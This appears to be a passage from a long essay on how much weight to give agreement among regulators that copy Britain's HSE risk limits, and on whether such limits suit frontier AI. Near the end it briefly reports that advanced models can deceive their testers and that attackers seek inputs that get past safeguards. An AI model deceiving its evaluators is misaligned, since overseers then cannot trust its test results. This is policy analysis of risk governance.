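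The Office for Nuclear Regulation then held an eight-week public consultation on its safety principles, which closed on 18 September 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The review behind it covers some of the radiation targets for workers and the public, so those derived figures could change. The government had wanted the regulator to use the panel's conclusions in the same review. But according to Wangmo, the new risk definitions were still overdue when the consultation closed, so people had to respond without them.

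## How much is agreement worth when the sources depend on one another?

Suppose twelve regulators use the same risk limit, but most of them took it from Britain and hardly anyone tested it afterwards. Their agreement is worth less than twelve independent opinions, but it may still be worth more than one. How much more depends on how likely the regulators were to make the same mistake.

People who combine forecasts have the same problem. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied how much a decision-maker can learn from several sources whose errors are related. They found that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on the group's precision "tend to be remarkably low".

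### Counting independent sources

The simplest case has n equally accurate sources, with the same correlation ρ between the errors of every pair. When ρ is 0, knowing one source's error doesn't help us predict another's, and when ρ is 1, all the sources make the same error.

Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error (its average squared size) by n. If the errors are correlated, the sources share part of the error and averaging can't remove that part. The variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of what it was for one source. The number of independent sources that would do equally well is therefore

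effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ:

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regulators | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 12 regulators | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 regulators | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

These values of ρ are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation between regulators' errors, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because that would require knowing the right limit.

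Still, the table shows how little a long list of regulators can add. At a correlation of 0.5, the twelfth regulator contributes about a hundredth of an independent opinion. Two regulators who had worked separately would provide more evidence than any number of regulators correlated at 0.5.

Correlations this high are common among experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. They all received the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were as closely correlated as their forecasts, the thirteen were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

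That "if" matters because good forecasters will agree with each other simply by being right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times out of six must agree at least two-thirds of the time. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that people depend on each other. Their agreement is worth less when they tend to make the same mistakes.

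Broomell and Budescu also modelled where such correlations come from. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of several cues, with some random error. The correlation between the cues was especially important. For a regulator setting a risk limit, the cues might be death rates in dangerous jobs, the risk from natural hazards and the advice of radiation specialists. Two regulators who have never heard of each other could consult closely related figures and make much the same error.

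The formula needs care when a few regulators are independent and the rest are not. Suppose that ten of the twelve either are HSE or copied its number exactly, while the other two each worked out their own. Giving the three independent numbers equal weight yields the full value of three opinions. Averaging all twelve limits yields the value of only 1.4 independent opinions, because HSE's error gets ten-twelfths of the weight. A reader who doesn't know which limits are copies therefore learns less from the list of twelve than from a list of the three independent numbers.

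Real lineages are more complicated than this. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that one can sometimes calculate exactly how many independent experts a group of dependent experts is worth, and sometimes only set upper and lower bounds.

Broomell and Budescu describe Hogarth's related finding that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is better than simply adding the most accurate individuals. On that reasoning, someone who already has HSE's figure of 1 in a million learns more from the American nuclear regulator's safety goals, which started from American accident data, than from another body that cites HSE.

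### What each adoption does to the odds

A regulator that considers an existing limit usually either adopts it or doesn't. Averaging works for estimates, but Bayes' rule is more useful for this kind of yes-or-no evidence. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose the claim is that the common band matches considered public judgment, meaning the risk people would accept if they knew about it and had thought it over. Suppose also that an independent regulator has a 60% chance of adopting the band if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Adoption is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so each independent adoption multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, and four multiply them by 3⁴ = 81.

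If one regulator judges independently and three others copy it blindly, their agreement multiplies the odds that the number is suitable by only 3. The copiers would have adopted the number whether or not it was suitable, so they leave the odds unchanged.

Most copying is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each copier always accepts a suitable number but would reject an unsuitable one half the time, independently of the other copiers. Each copier is twice as likely to accept the number if it is suitable than if it is not, so three copiers contribute a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Multiplying by the factor of 3 from the original adoption gives 24.

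The table shows the effect on someone who starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the band matches public judgment, a probability of about 9%:

| Four regulators adopt the band | Factor | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| All four judge independently | 81 | 89% |
| Three copy, with separate checks that catch half of unsuitable numbers | 24 | 71% |
| Three copy, all using the same check, which catches half | 6 | 38% |
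| Three copy, with separate checks that catch a tenth | 4.1 | 29% |
| Three copy blindly | 3 | 23% |

So even a mediocre check is worth a lot if each copier does its own. If all three rely on the same check, they will all accept the number or all reject it, so the second and third copiers add no evidence.

A factor of 24 is hard to justify for the band's upper limits. Ireland's energy regulator published no check that an unsuitable number would have failed, so its adoption of the limits should count for a factor only slightly above 1. The Danish check of 1 in a million against local death rates should count for a little more.

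The factor of 24 also assumes that copiers never reject a suitable number. That assumption is too strong, because a regulator may reject a suitable limit out of caution or to suit local politics. If the assumption held, a single rejection by a regulator that had checked the number would prove the number unsuitable.

Copiers might more realistically accept a suitable number 80% of the time and an unsuitable one 50% of the time. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the number is suitable by 1.6, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.4. One independent adoption and three checked copies together multiply the odds by about 12. If two other regulators checked the number and rejected it, the factor falls to about 2, which is less than the factor for the independent adoption alone.

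A list of bodies that use the band leaves out rejections, so they are easy to miss. If adoptions count as evidence for 1 in 10,000, Michael Barnes's call for a stricter limit should count as evidence against it.

### Can a follower's opinion add anything?

Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. One option is to count how many other experts agree with each. Goldman objects that the extra supporters may be like the followers of a guru, who believe whatever the guru believes. Rumours have the same weakness, since hearing one from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four only repeated what they had heard.

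Goldman supported this with Bayes' rule. Once we know that one expert believes a claim, the evidence added by a second believer depends on how much more likely the second would be to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. If the two probabilities are equal, the second opinion adds no evidence.

A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds no evidence if the percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A regulator that sometimes departs from HSE, for reasons unrelated to whether HSE is right, would be in the same position.

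A second opinion can avoid this problem in two ways. The second expert can reach the conclusion completely independently, for example through a new experiment. Or the expert can start from the first one's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. For a risk limit, the second way would mean checking whether HSE's argument about miners and roofers holds in another country.

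The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent unless we have evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, so independence is a poor default. This disagreement hardly matters for risk limits, because there is plenty of evidence that regulators influenced one another.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, and ends with a qualified defence of going by how many experts hold a view.

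In an information cascade, people make the same choice one after another and sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what earlier people chose. Suppose several regulators consider a limit in turn. They start with even odds that it is suitable, and each has some private evidence that points the right way two times out of three. The first adopts the limit because its evidence is favourable. The second also has favourable evidence and does the same. (If its evidence had been unfavourable, the two would have cancelled out, and we can assume it would have declined.)

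The third regulator can infer that both earlier ones had favourable evidence. Even if its own evidence is unfavourable, the two favourable pieces outweigh it, so the regulator adopts the limit anyway. Every later regulator is in the same position, so twenty adoptions reveal only two pieces of evidence. If the limit is unsuitable, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two regulators will both be misled and all the others will follow them.

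Each of these regulators made a reasonable decision, and none followed blindly. But later observers lose eighteen pieces of evidence they could have used. Regulators can avoid this loss by publishing their own evidence even when it doesn't change their decision.

Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady. According to Barnett, she argued in 2013 that dependent opinions tend to add support as long as the follower thinks critically. Barnett gives the example of Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first checks either the answer or that Beth is good at logic, we have more reason to trust the answer. Lackey agreed that copying without thought adds nothing, but blamed this on Chad's irrationality rather than his dependence.

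Barnett accepts much of this but thinks that dependence still matters by itself. In his main example, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by how it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They all say that the chicken is male. They are rational and may have discovered the method separately, but their judgments together are worth no more than one of them. Barnett explains that agreement is informative only if it could have failed to happen, and anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree.

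This applies rather well to the Dutch and Danish arguments for 1 in a million, which both took 1% of the lowest death rate of any age group. The two death rates were about the same, so the answers were bound to match even if the Danish agency had thought of that rule by itself, and the match would only confirm the arithmetic.

Barnett also has an answer to the case where Chad checks Beth's ability and then copies her answer. If we already know that Chad found Beth reliable, we learn nothing more when he writes down the same answer. Our reason to trust the answer is Chad's opinion of Beth, and we would have that even if he had missed the exam.

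Lackey and Barnett would therefore probably both agree that Ireland's decision to follow HSE is evidence of something. A regulator with the same legal test chose to follow HSE, which supports HSE's general competence. The choice gives much weaker support to the 1 in 10,000 figure, because a competent regulator can still publish a number based on a weak argument.

In another of Barnett's examples, a student called Dawn asks three friends for their answers and gives the majority answer. Dawn is reliable, perhaps more so than any of the friends, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard from all three. Similarly, a consultant who surveys published criteria and reports the most common value, much as Cornwell and Meyer did, adds nothing for someone who has already seen those criteria.

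### Why independence is not enough

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, gives a reason to doubt that regulators' agreement would mean more if they worked alone. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén had offered a mathematical proof that agreement is more reliable when experts make up their own minds. Wright found that the proof depends on the assumption that independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. If they are instead equally likely to agree when it is false, the result is reversed. We can't tell from the mathematics which assumption is right, so we need some account of how the experts actually reason.

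Wright's own account is that experts make fewer mistakes when they criticise a claim from different points of view. Ten identical experts working separately just check the same evidence ten times. Two experts who talk to each other may do better than two who don't, because each can rule out possibilities the other could not.

If Wright is correct, a borrowed limit could have better support than several independent ones. If HSE's number had survived serious criticism from trade unions, neighbours of chemical plants, economists and engineers, it would deserve more confidence than four matching numbers from four separate teams of engineers. HSE's limits got little or no criticism of that sort, but this is a flaw in how people examined them, and it would count equally against a number that nobody had copied.

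### When everyone has the same evidence

Even regulators who read each other's work critically may be limited by their reliance on the same sources. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic result on group decisions, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict by majority vote if each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors vote independently. With 101 such jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

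*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the scene of a crime. A juror who reasons perfectly might still convict. If we know that the defendant is innocent and the first ten jurors have voted guilty, we should expect the eleventh to vote guilty too, because the evidence they all saw is probably misleading.

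In this model, each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence in the best possible way. As the jury gets larger, the majority becomes almost certain to do so, but the chance that its verdict is correct only approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and each of 101 jurors has a 60% chance of interpreting it in the best possible way. The majority is then right about 88% of the time, and adding jurors can't raise this above 90%.

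Dietrich and List consider a trial in which guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the jurors share evidence that points to the correct verdict 90% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. They conclude that if proof beyond reasonable doubt requires 95% confidence, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not justify a conviction.

None of these jurors influenced each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns against assuming that people's judgments are statistically independent just because they didn't influence each other. Shared evidence, concepts and methods can produce the same errors. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who had similar theories and looked at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

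Radiation specialists, chemical consultants and HSE all relied on the same claim to support the figure of 1 in a million, that people take no notice of so small a risk. If the claim is false, or true only of risks that people choose for themselves, they are all wrong in the same way. If another regulator read the same documents carefully and agreed, we could be more confident that the 1970s literature supports the figure. A good study of how people react to risks of different sizes would be more useful, because it would provide new evidence about the claim itself.

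A foreign regulator could have gathered new evidence on the upper limits from its own country's death rates, but no amount of such data would test the shared assumption that existing practice is a fair guide to what risk is tolerable.

### What would the regulators be agreeing about?

All of this assumes that there is an objectively correct answer for the regulators to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe this as the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. It is safe in a criminal trial, where the defendant either did it or didn't, but much less safe for a limit on tolerable risk, which is a value judgment. Two people could agree on every fact about a chemical plant and still disagree about whether its neighbours should have to bear a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

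That doesn't make the limit just a matter of taste, since some reasons for a stricter or laxer limit are better than others. But it does make "the regulators agree, so the limit is probably right" an unclear argument. The argument becomes much clearer if we replace "right" with a factual claim that the agreement could support. At least three such claims are possible, and they lead to quite different conclusions.

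One is that the limit reflects what people accept. This is the claim in the Bayesian example, and it would be the most useful because it comes closest to a reason for imposing the limit on somebody. But agreement supports it only if regulators are more likely to choose a number when the public would accept it. A regulator that never asks the public, and bases its limit on existing death rates or on what operators can manage, may be just as likely to choose the number either way. Its factor is then 1 instead of 3, and four such regulators leave the odds unchanged, even if none of them influenced another. Copying is therefore only one problem with using the common band as evidence of public opinion.

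Agreement might instead show what regulators can enforce, and for that purpose it matters much less who copied whom. Ireland took its upper limits from HSE, but it has to apply them to its own operators, with its own inspectors and courts. If the limits had proved unworkable, the regulator would have had a reason to change them. Their continued use in several countries is therefore partly independent evidence that a regulator can operate a system with such limits.

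It is still not very strong evidence, because an inspector needs little power to enforce a limit that almost every plant already meets. At best we learn that the limit is workable, but a limit ten times stricter could be equally workable.

The agreement may also show what industry can achieve, and the evidence for this is better. Each plant that meets the limit is evidence that the limit can be met, regardless of who proposed it. Some dependence remains, because multinational companies use similar designs everywhere and risk analysts often share failure rates.

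Even if those rates are accurate, they show only that a government can adopt 1 in 10,000 without closing its chemical industry, not that 1 in 10,000 is strict enough. An argument from what is achievable can just as easily support a stricter number, as it did with HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations. What is achievable also depends on the technology. A limit that is easy to meet at a gas terminal might be impossible to meet at an old dam, and too lax for something that engineers can make much safer.

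Regulators sometimes want the same limit as everyone else for consistency, and copying does not weaken that reason. Companies can then use one set of calculations in several countries, and nobody has to explain why two neighbouring sites face different rules. The British government gave a reason like this in 2026 for telling its nuclear risk panel to leave HSE's boundaries alone. Every new adopter makes the reason stronger, even one that copies without thinking. But it would be just as strong if everybody had settled on 1 in 20,000, so it does not support one number over another.

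## What weight can the agreement lend to a risk threshold for AI?

Researchers who write about AI have begun to cite Britain's nuclear limits. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) asked how companies and regulators should decide whether an AI system is too dangerous to develop or release. They used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. They distinguished capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given harm. A capability threshold might require that a model be unable to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, while a risk threshold might require that it not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 1 in 100,000.

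HSE's limits are risk thresholds too, so they are an obvious place to look for a number. Their value for AI depends partly on how many regulators reached them independently, and at least as much on whether a number that suits a chemical plant would suit a technology that might kill people everywhere at once.

### How the nuclear limits entered writing on AI

Koessler and colleagues illustrated risk thresholds with two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. They wrote that in Britain's nuclear industry, the risk of death for a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 "per plant-year" and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

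They took the nuclear figures from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The 2020 revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* takes both figures from HSE's 2001 document and applies them to a whole site, not to each facility on it. If five facilities on one site each gave the same neighbour a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, all five would just meet a per-facility limit, but ONR would add the risks together to get 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. ONR has separate targets for single facilities, and a facility that just meets them would give a neighbour a risk of about 1 in 100,000.

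"Per plant-year" is closer to HSE's 1992 wording, because HSE proposed its public limit for any single large plant. It is a slightly loose paraphrase of ONR.

Taking "per plant-year" to mean a rate of accidents would be a bigger mistake. Nuclear regulators do set limits on accident rates. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of industries for the International Center for Future Generations, reports an American limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on the chance of core damage. ONR's number is the same, but it is the chance that one particular neighbour dies, whereas core damage may kill nobody.

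*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats both examples and credits Koessler and colleagues. Its nuclear example omits the words "of a member of the public", so readers cannot tell that HSE's general limit for workers is ten times higher. The shortened version happens to be right for nuclear accidents, because ONR uses 1 in 10,000 for people on the site as well. Most of their risk comes from normal operation, and the limit for accidents has to leave room for it.

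The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post about a discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris, also gives the aviation example, with the same credit. Someone who found the example in all three publications might think that AI researchers had surveyed other industries three times, when two of the publications had relied on the first.

None of these authors argues that AI should have a limit of 1 in a million because so many regulators use that figure. Koessler and colleagues thought that most regulators had reviewed and copied thresholds from other industries or countries, and that this might explain why so many share the same number. They named HSE, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Maritime Organization as examples, and existing shipping criteria use HSE's numbers. They suggested that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because its benefits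 may not be comparable to any other industry's. Ziosi and colleagues used their examples from established industries only to show that these industries state their limits in terms of probability and severity.

Behrens and Özcan do argue from agreement, but their argument is about regulatory institutions rather than numbers. They compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that in all four, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must prove they meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking. The numbers varied more. France's limit on reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one, and Behrens and Özcan judged that numerical thresholds matter less in Britain than in France or the United States.

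Behrens and Özcan's evidence has some of the same weaknesses as a list of matching limits. Countries follow shared international standards within each industry, so the comparison is closer to four cases than to dozens. They also chose these industries partly because they had well-developed systems for assessing risk, so they were likely to find such systems. But there is a good argument for government limits that doesn't depend on an analogy with other industries. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company has poor incentives to choose the right limit when other people bear much of the harm.

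### What AI companies and European rules use instead

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define these by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Most chose capabilities, and Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that frontier AI developers still mostly relied on them. Meta would stop a release or further development if a model reached a threshold, while Anthropic and OpenAI had a series of levels, each requiring stronger safeguards.

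The EU's AI Act uses yet another measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a useful first filter because it is easy to measure early, but a very imperfect guide to risk.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to HSE's approach. It calls for developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and to leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments, but the criteria need not be numerical. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer can describe a risk with a word such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or ranges of percentages and euros. A numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe would therefore go beyond what the code calls for and what most developers were doing in spring 2026.

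This caution is justified because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, as one consideration among several. If estimates improved, the risk thresholds could count for more.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, similarly allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself where it is high or where knowledge of the risk is uncertain. A capability threshold also focuses on the hazard, because it depends on what a model could do, even when nobody can yet say how likely the model is to do it. AI companies' practice is therefore closer to nuclear regulation than a comparison of published numbers suggests.

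The disadvantage is that a capability threshold doesn't measure how much danger remains. Two companies could set the same threshold for help with biological weapons and then release their models with very different safeguards, to very different users. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticize these thresholds for often leaving out the circumstances that determine how much harm a capability leads to. They would like developers to apply criteria more consistently, as in aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone.

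### A risk of killing everyone

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's individual risk from it is then 1 in a million a year, which is HSE's broadly acceptable level. A regulator that applied only the individual limits would not usually press the developer to make the system safer.

The world has about 8 billion people, so the expected number of deaths is about 8,000 a year. Over a century, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 10,000.

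An individual limit gives the same result for a very different situation. Suppose there were 8 million factories, each with 1,000 neighbours who face a 1 in a million risk of death a year, with the deaths occurring in separate accidents. About 8,000 people would die every year, and humanity would survive. The AI system would cause no deaths in almost every year, but in one year it might kill everyone. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths per year are the same in both cases.

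HSE explained in an appendix to its 1992 document that "the risk to an individual is not an adequate measure of the total risks", because the number of people at risk matters too. HSE and ONR therefore also set limits on large accidents. Anyone who takes only the individual figures from the British system leaves out those limits.

ONR's limit on large accidents gives a less reassuring result for the imaginary AI system. It covers nuclear accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people, and sets an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year and a lower level of 1 in 10 million a year. A 1 in a million chance of extinction is ten times the lower level, so a regulator who borrowed this test would still press for improvements, but it is a tenth of the upper level, so the regulator would not treat it as unacceptable. The test applies the same two levels however far the death toll exceeds 100, so it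 would treat a plant accident that killed 100 people the same as an AI system that killed everyone.

Sloping F-N lines do account for the number of deaths, but they give absurd results at this scale. HSE's inspectors used a line on which frequency multiplied by deaths is always 0.01. For 8 billion deaths, it would permit one accident in 800 billion years, nearly sixty times the age of the universe. The Dutch nuclear line, which Koessler and colleagues quote, is steeper, with the permitted frequency falling a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. Extended to 8 billion deaths, it would permit one accident in about 64 billion trillion years.

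These two answers differ by a factor of 80 billion. The regulators who drew the lines were thinking about accidents at particular installations and never had to decide how much worse human extinction would be.

Even for accidents causing 1,000 deaths, limits differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the unacceptable frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year for dangerous goods in transit in Britain and 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, though some of that gap probably comes from differences in what each one covers. The numbers that do agree are limits on one person's risk, which is the wrong measure for an AI catastrophe.

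Expected deaths may also understate how bad extinction would be, since it would prevent future generations from existing. HSE wrote in 1992 that the nuclear industry's policy had always been to protect future people at least as well as people alive now, and that discounting harm to their health was regarded as inappropriate. That policy limits the risk to each future person but doesn't address extinction.

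### Many models and one population

Few people live near more than one or two hazardous plants, so a limit for each plant keeps a person's total risk low. Frontier AI models could all affect the same 8 billion people. If twenty models each carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in a year, and the risks added up, the total would be about 1 in 500.

HSE faced a smaller version of this problem with reactors. It noted in 1992 that a major nuclear accident could come from any plant in a programme, so the risk from the "whole family of plants" mattered more than the risk from one. An AI regulator could set a limit on the total risk and divide it among developers, much as nuclear operators give each facility on a site a share of the site's limit. It would then have to decide who gets a share and how much to reserve for developers in other countries.

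The same question arises when a regulator decides which dangers a limit covers. American space regulators used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, each 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total nearly unchanged. If an AI regulator copied 1 in 10,000 as the limit for biological attacks, then again for cyberattacks and again for loss of control, it would triple the total risk it permits without noticing.

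AI developers often measure only marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what already exists. Suppose each new model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. Measured this way, each release carries a tenth of the risk that HSE's limit for the public allows, but after ten releases the total has reached that limit. Ziosi and colleagues report a worry that shifting baselines could hide this gradual increase, especially when companies compare their models with competitors'. Koessler and colleagues add that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

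A yearly limit also assumes that the danger is fairly steady. Releasing an AI model may be a single decision that nobody can reverse, and the danger might be greatest in the first few months. If a release carried a one-off risk of 1 in 1,000, the developer could spread it over 20 years, get 1 in 20,000 a year, and appear to meet HSE's limit for the public. Under ONR's 2026 draft, a nuclear operator who wants to run a higher risk for a short time should not rely solely on averaging it over a longer period. The operator should also show that it could reverse the situation or recover control if something went wrong.

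A period can also be too short. Koessler and colleagues considered a 12-month period for AI because it fits the business cycle, but pointed out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A limit on harm within 12 months of a model's release would miss an attack that the model helped someone begin in the first week and finish in the third year.

### Estimates without accident records

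HSE could draw on death rates from many industries when it set its limit for workers. ONR tells inspectors to compare the limits with best estimates of risk, because the framework used actual industrial information. AI has no comparable record. Experts at the AI Action Summit said probabilistic limits would be hard to set because there is little data on past incidents and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to estimate easily.

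As with industrial plants, a few decades without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the risk was low enough. Observers would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000.

Nuclear engineers get round this by calculating the chance of a rare accident from the rates of more common failures. In HSE's simplified example, a reactor's main feedwater pumps fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both happening is 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers have records of how often pumps fail, so at least part of the estimate comes from experience.

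Researchers can also divide an AI risk into steps, but most of the numbers would come from judgment. Koessler and colleagues mention a biological attack with five stages: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If assessors give an attacker a 1 in 10 chance at each stage, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. If the true chance at each stage is 1 in 5, the chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,000. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would accept the first risk and reject the second, even though the assessors were wrong by only a factor of two at each stage.

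A strict limit also encourages companies to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different stages, so that no one assessor can easily steer the final number. This should reduce deliberate bias, but it won't help if all the assessors have the same mistaken idea of how an attack would happen.

HSE did not read its small numbers literally. It explained that when engineers calculate a 1 in a million chance of a serious failure, they mean it is about a hundred times less likely than risks people can judge from experience, such as dying in a traffic accident. In 1988 it had also widened its estimate for an uncontrolled release from 1 in a million to a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, to allow for human error and other things it could not calculate. An AI regulator would need a similar allowance but would have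 very little to base it on.

Software was already a particular difficulty in 1992. HSE's working group, which included Bev Littlewood, the director of a university centre for software reliability, concluded that designers could not justify claiming that safety software would fail less than about once in 10,000 demands. A program has too many possible inputs to test, and its specification may leave out something important about the plant. In the reactor example, a shutdown system that failed once in 10,000 demands would raise the annual chance of an accident from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million.

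That number is still small, but only because the pumps seldom fail. An AI safeguard may have to work far more often. If it had to block a million dangerous requests a year and failed once in 10,000 times, a hundred would get through. HSE's solution for reactors was to back up the software with a simpler system of conventional hardware. A similar backup might help with an AI system that operates machinery, but it could not take back dangerous advice that a user has already read.

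HSE's figure described what engineers could demonstrate at the time, not a permanent limit on software. AI developers can run very large numbers of tests. About 30,000 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, and 3 million would do the same for 1 in a million. But as HSE pointed out, the tests have to represent how people will actually use the program. Attackers look for inputs that the testers didn't think of, so a model could pass 3 million tests and still be unreliable against a determined attacker. Behrens and Özcan also note that advanced models can deceive the people who test them.

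Some experts at the summit disputed that AI is too new for numerical limits, replying that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Their objection is reasonable, since waiting for complete data could mean waiting until after a disaster. But HSE recalls that designers of the first nuclear stations had no way to quantify the risk of plant failure. They relied on very robust equipment and several layers of protection, and the calculations came over the following decades. The nuclear example therefore supports starting the discussion early, but it doesn't show that a regulator could have enforced a limit of 1 in 10,000 from the beginning.

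### Benefits and consent

HSE's idea of a tolerable risk depends on a benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator should consider benefits when it chooses a limit, even if it does not let companies cite benefits as a reason for exceeding it.

This could make HSE's numbers too strict for some AI systems. If a medical system saved many thousands of lives a year, a society might sensibly accept more risk from it than from a paint factory. The same numbers could be too lax for a system whose main benefit was to help one company overtake another. The agreement between regulators doesn't help decide how much risk an AI system's benefits justify, because the regulators were weighing the benefits of chemicals, energy and transport.

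The people at risk from AI also have less say in the decision. HSE wrote in 1992 that the decision to run a major risk on society's behalf has to go through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. Most people near a British reactor can vote in British elections and complain to a British regulator, while most of those an AI catastrophe would kill have no vote in the country where the developer is based.

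HSE's lower figure also partly reflects how a regulator allocates its resources, which the 2026 draft makes clearer. ONR keeps 1 in a million a year but renames it the "regulatory focus level". ONR thinks that studying a safety case further below this level would be a poor use of its resources. It tells inspectors that the figure is not a target and that the risk framework has no legal status. A nuclear regulator has many facilities to inspect and must decide where to spend its time. An AI regulator would have far fewer frontier developers to watch, and saving inspectors' time is a weak reason to limit scrutiny of a possible extinction.

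The differences between industrial plants and frontier AI matter more than who copied whom. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a limit suited to industrial plants would also suit frontier AI, and sees no other reason to use it for AI. If they are 50% sure that 1 in 10,000 is right for industry, they should give it a 5% chance of being right for AI. If strong and fully independent agreement raised the 50% to 90%, the 5% would rise only to 9%. The actual agreement on the upper limits is much weaker, because most adopters rely on HSE and made few checks of their own.

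### Uses that do not depend on agreement

HSE's limits can still be useful for AI, and they already apply to some of it, because HSE's public limit covers large plants in any industry. If an AI system controls a chemical works, the risk to the neighbours should not be allowed to rise just because software has replaced a human operator. The same kind of accident would harm the same people, and the only new difficulty is estimating how often the software will fail.

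The limits can also serve as a check on consistency. If a government would close a chemical plant that gave one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, but let a company run an AI system that gave every citizen the same chance, it should be able to explain why. This argument depends on what the government already does, so it holds even if the government copied its chemical limit from Britain. Koessler and colleagues argue similarly that risk thresholds within AI could stop a company from spending heavily on one danger while neglecting another just as serious.

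A familiar number could also help start a public debate, because people may find it easier to object to 1 in 10,000 than to a promise that a model is "safe". HSE published its figures in 1988 partly to start one. Companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, and Koessler and colleagues argue that the difficulty of choosing a limit is a reason to begin early.

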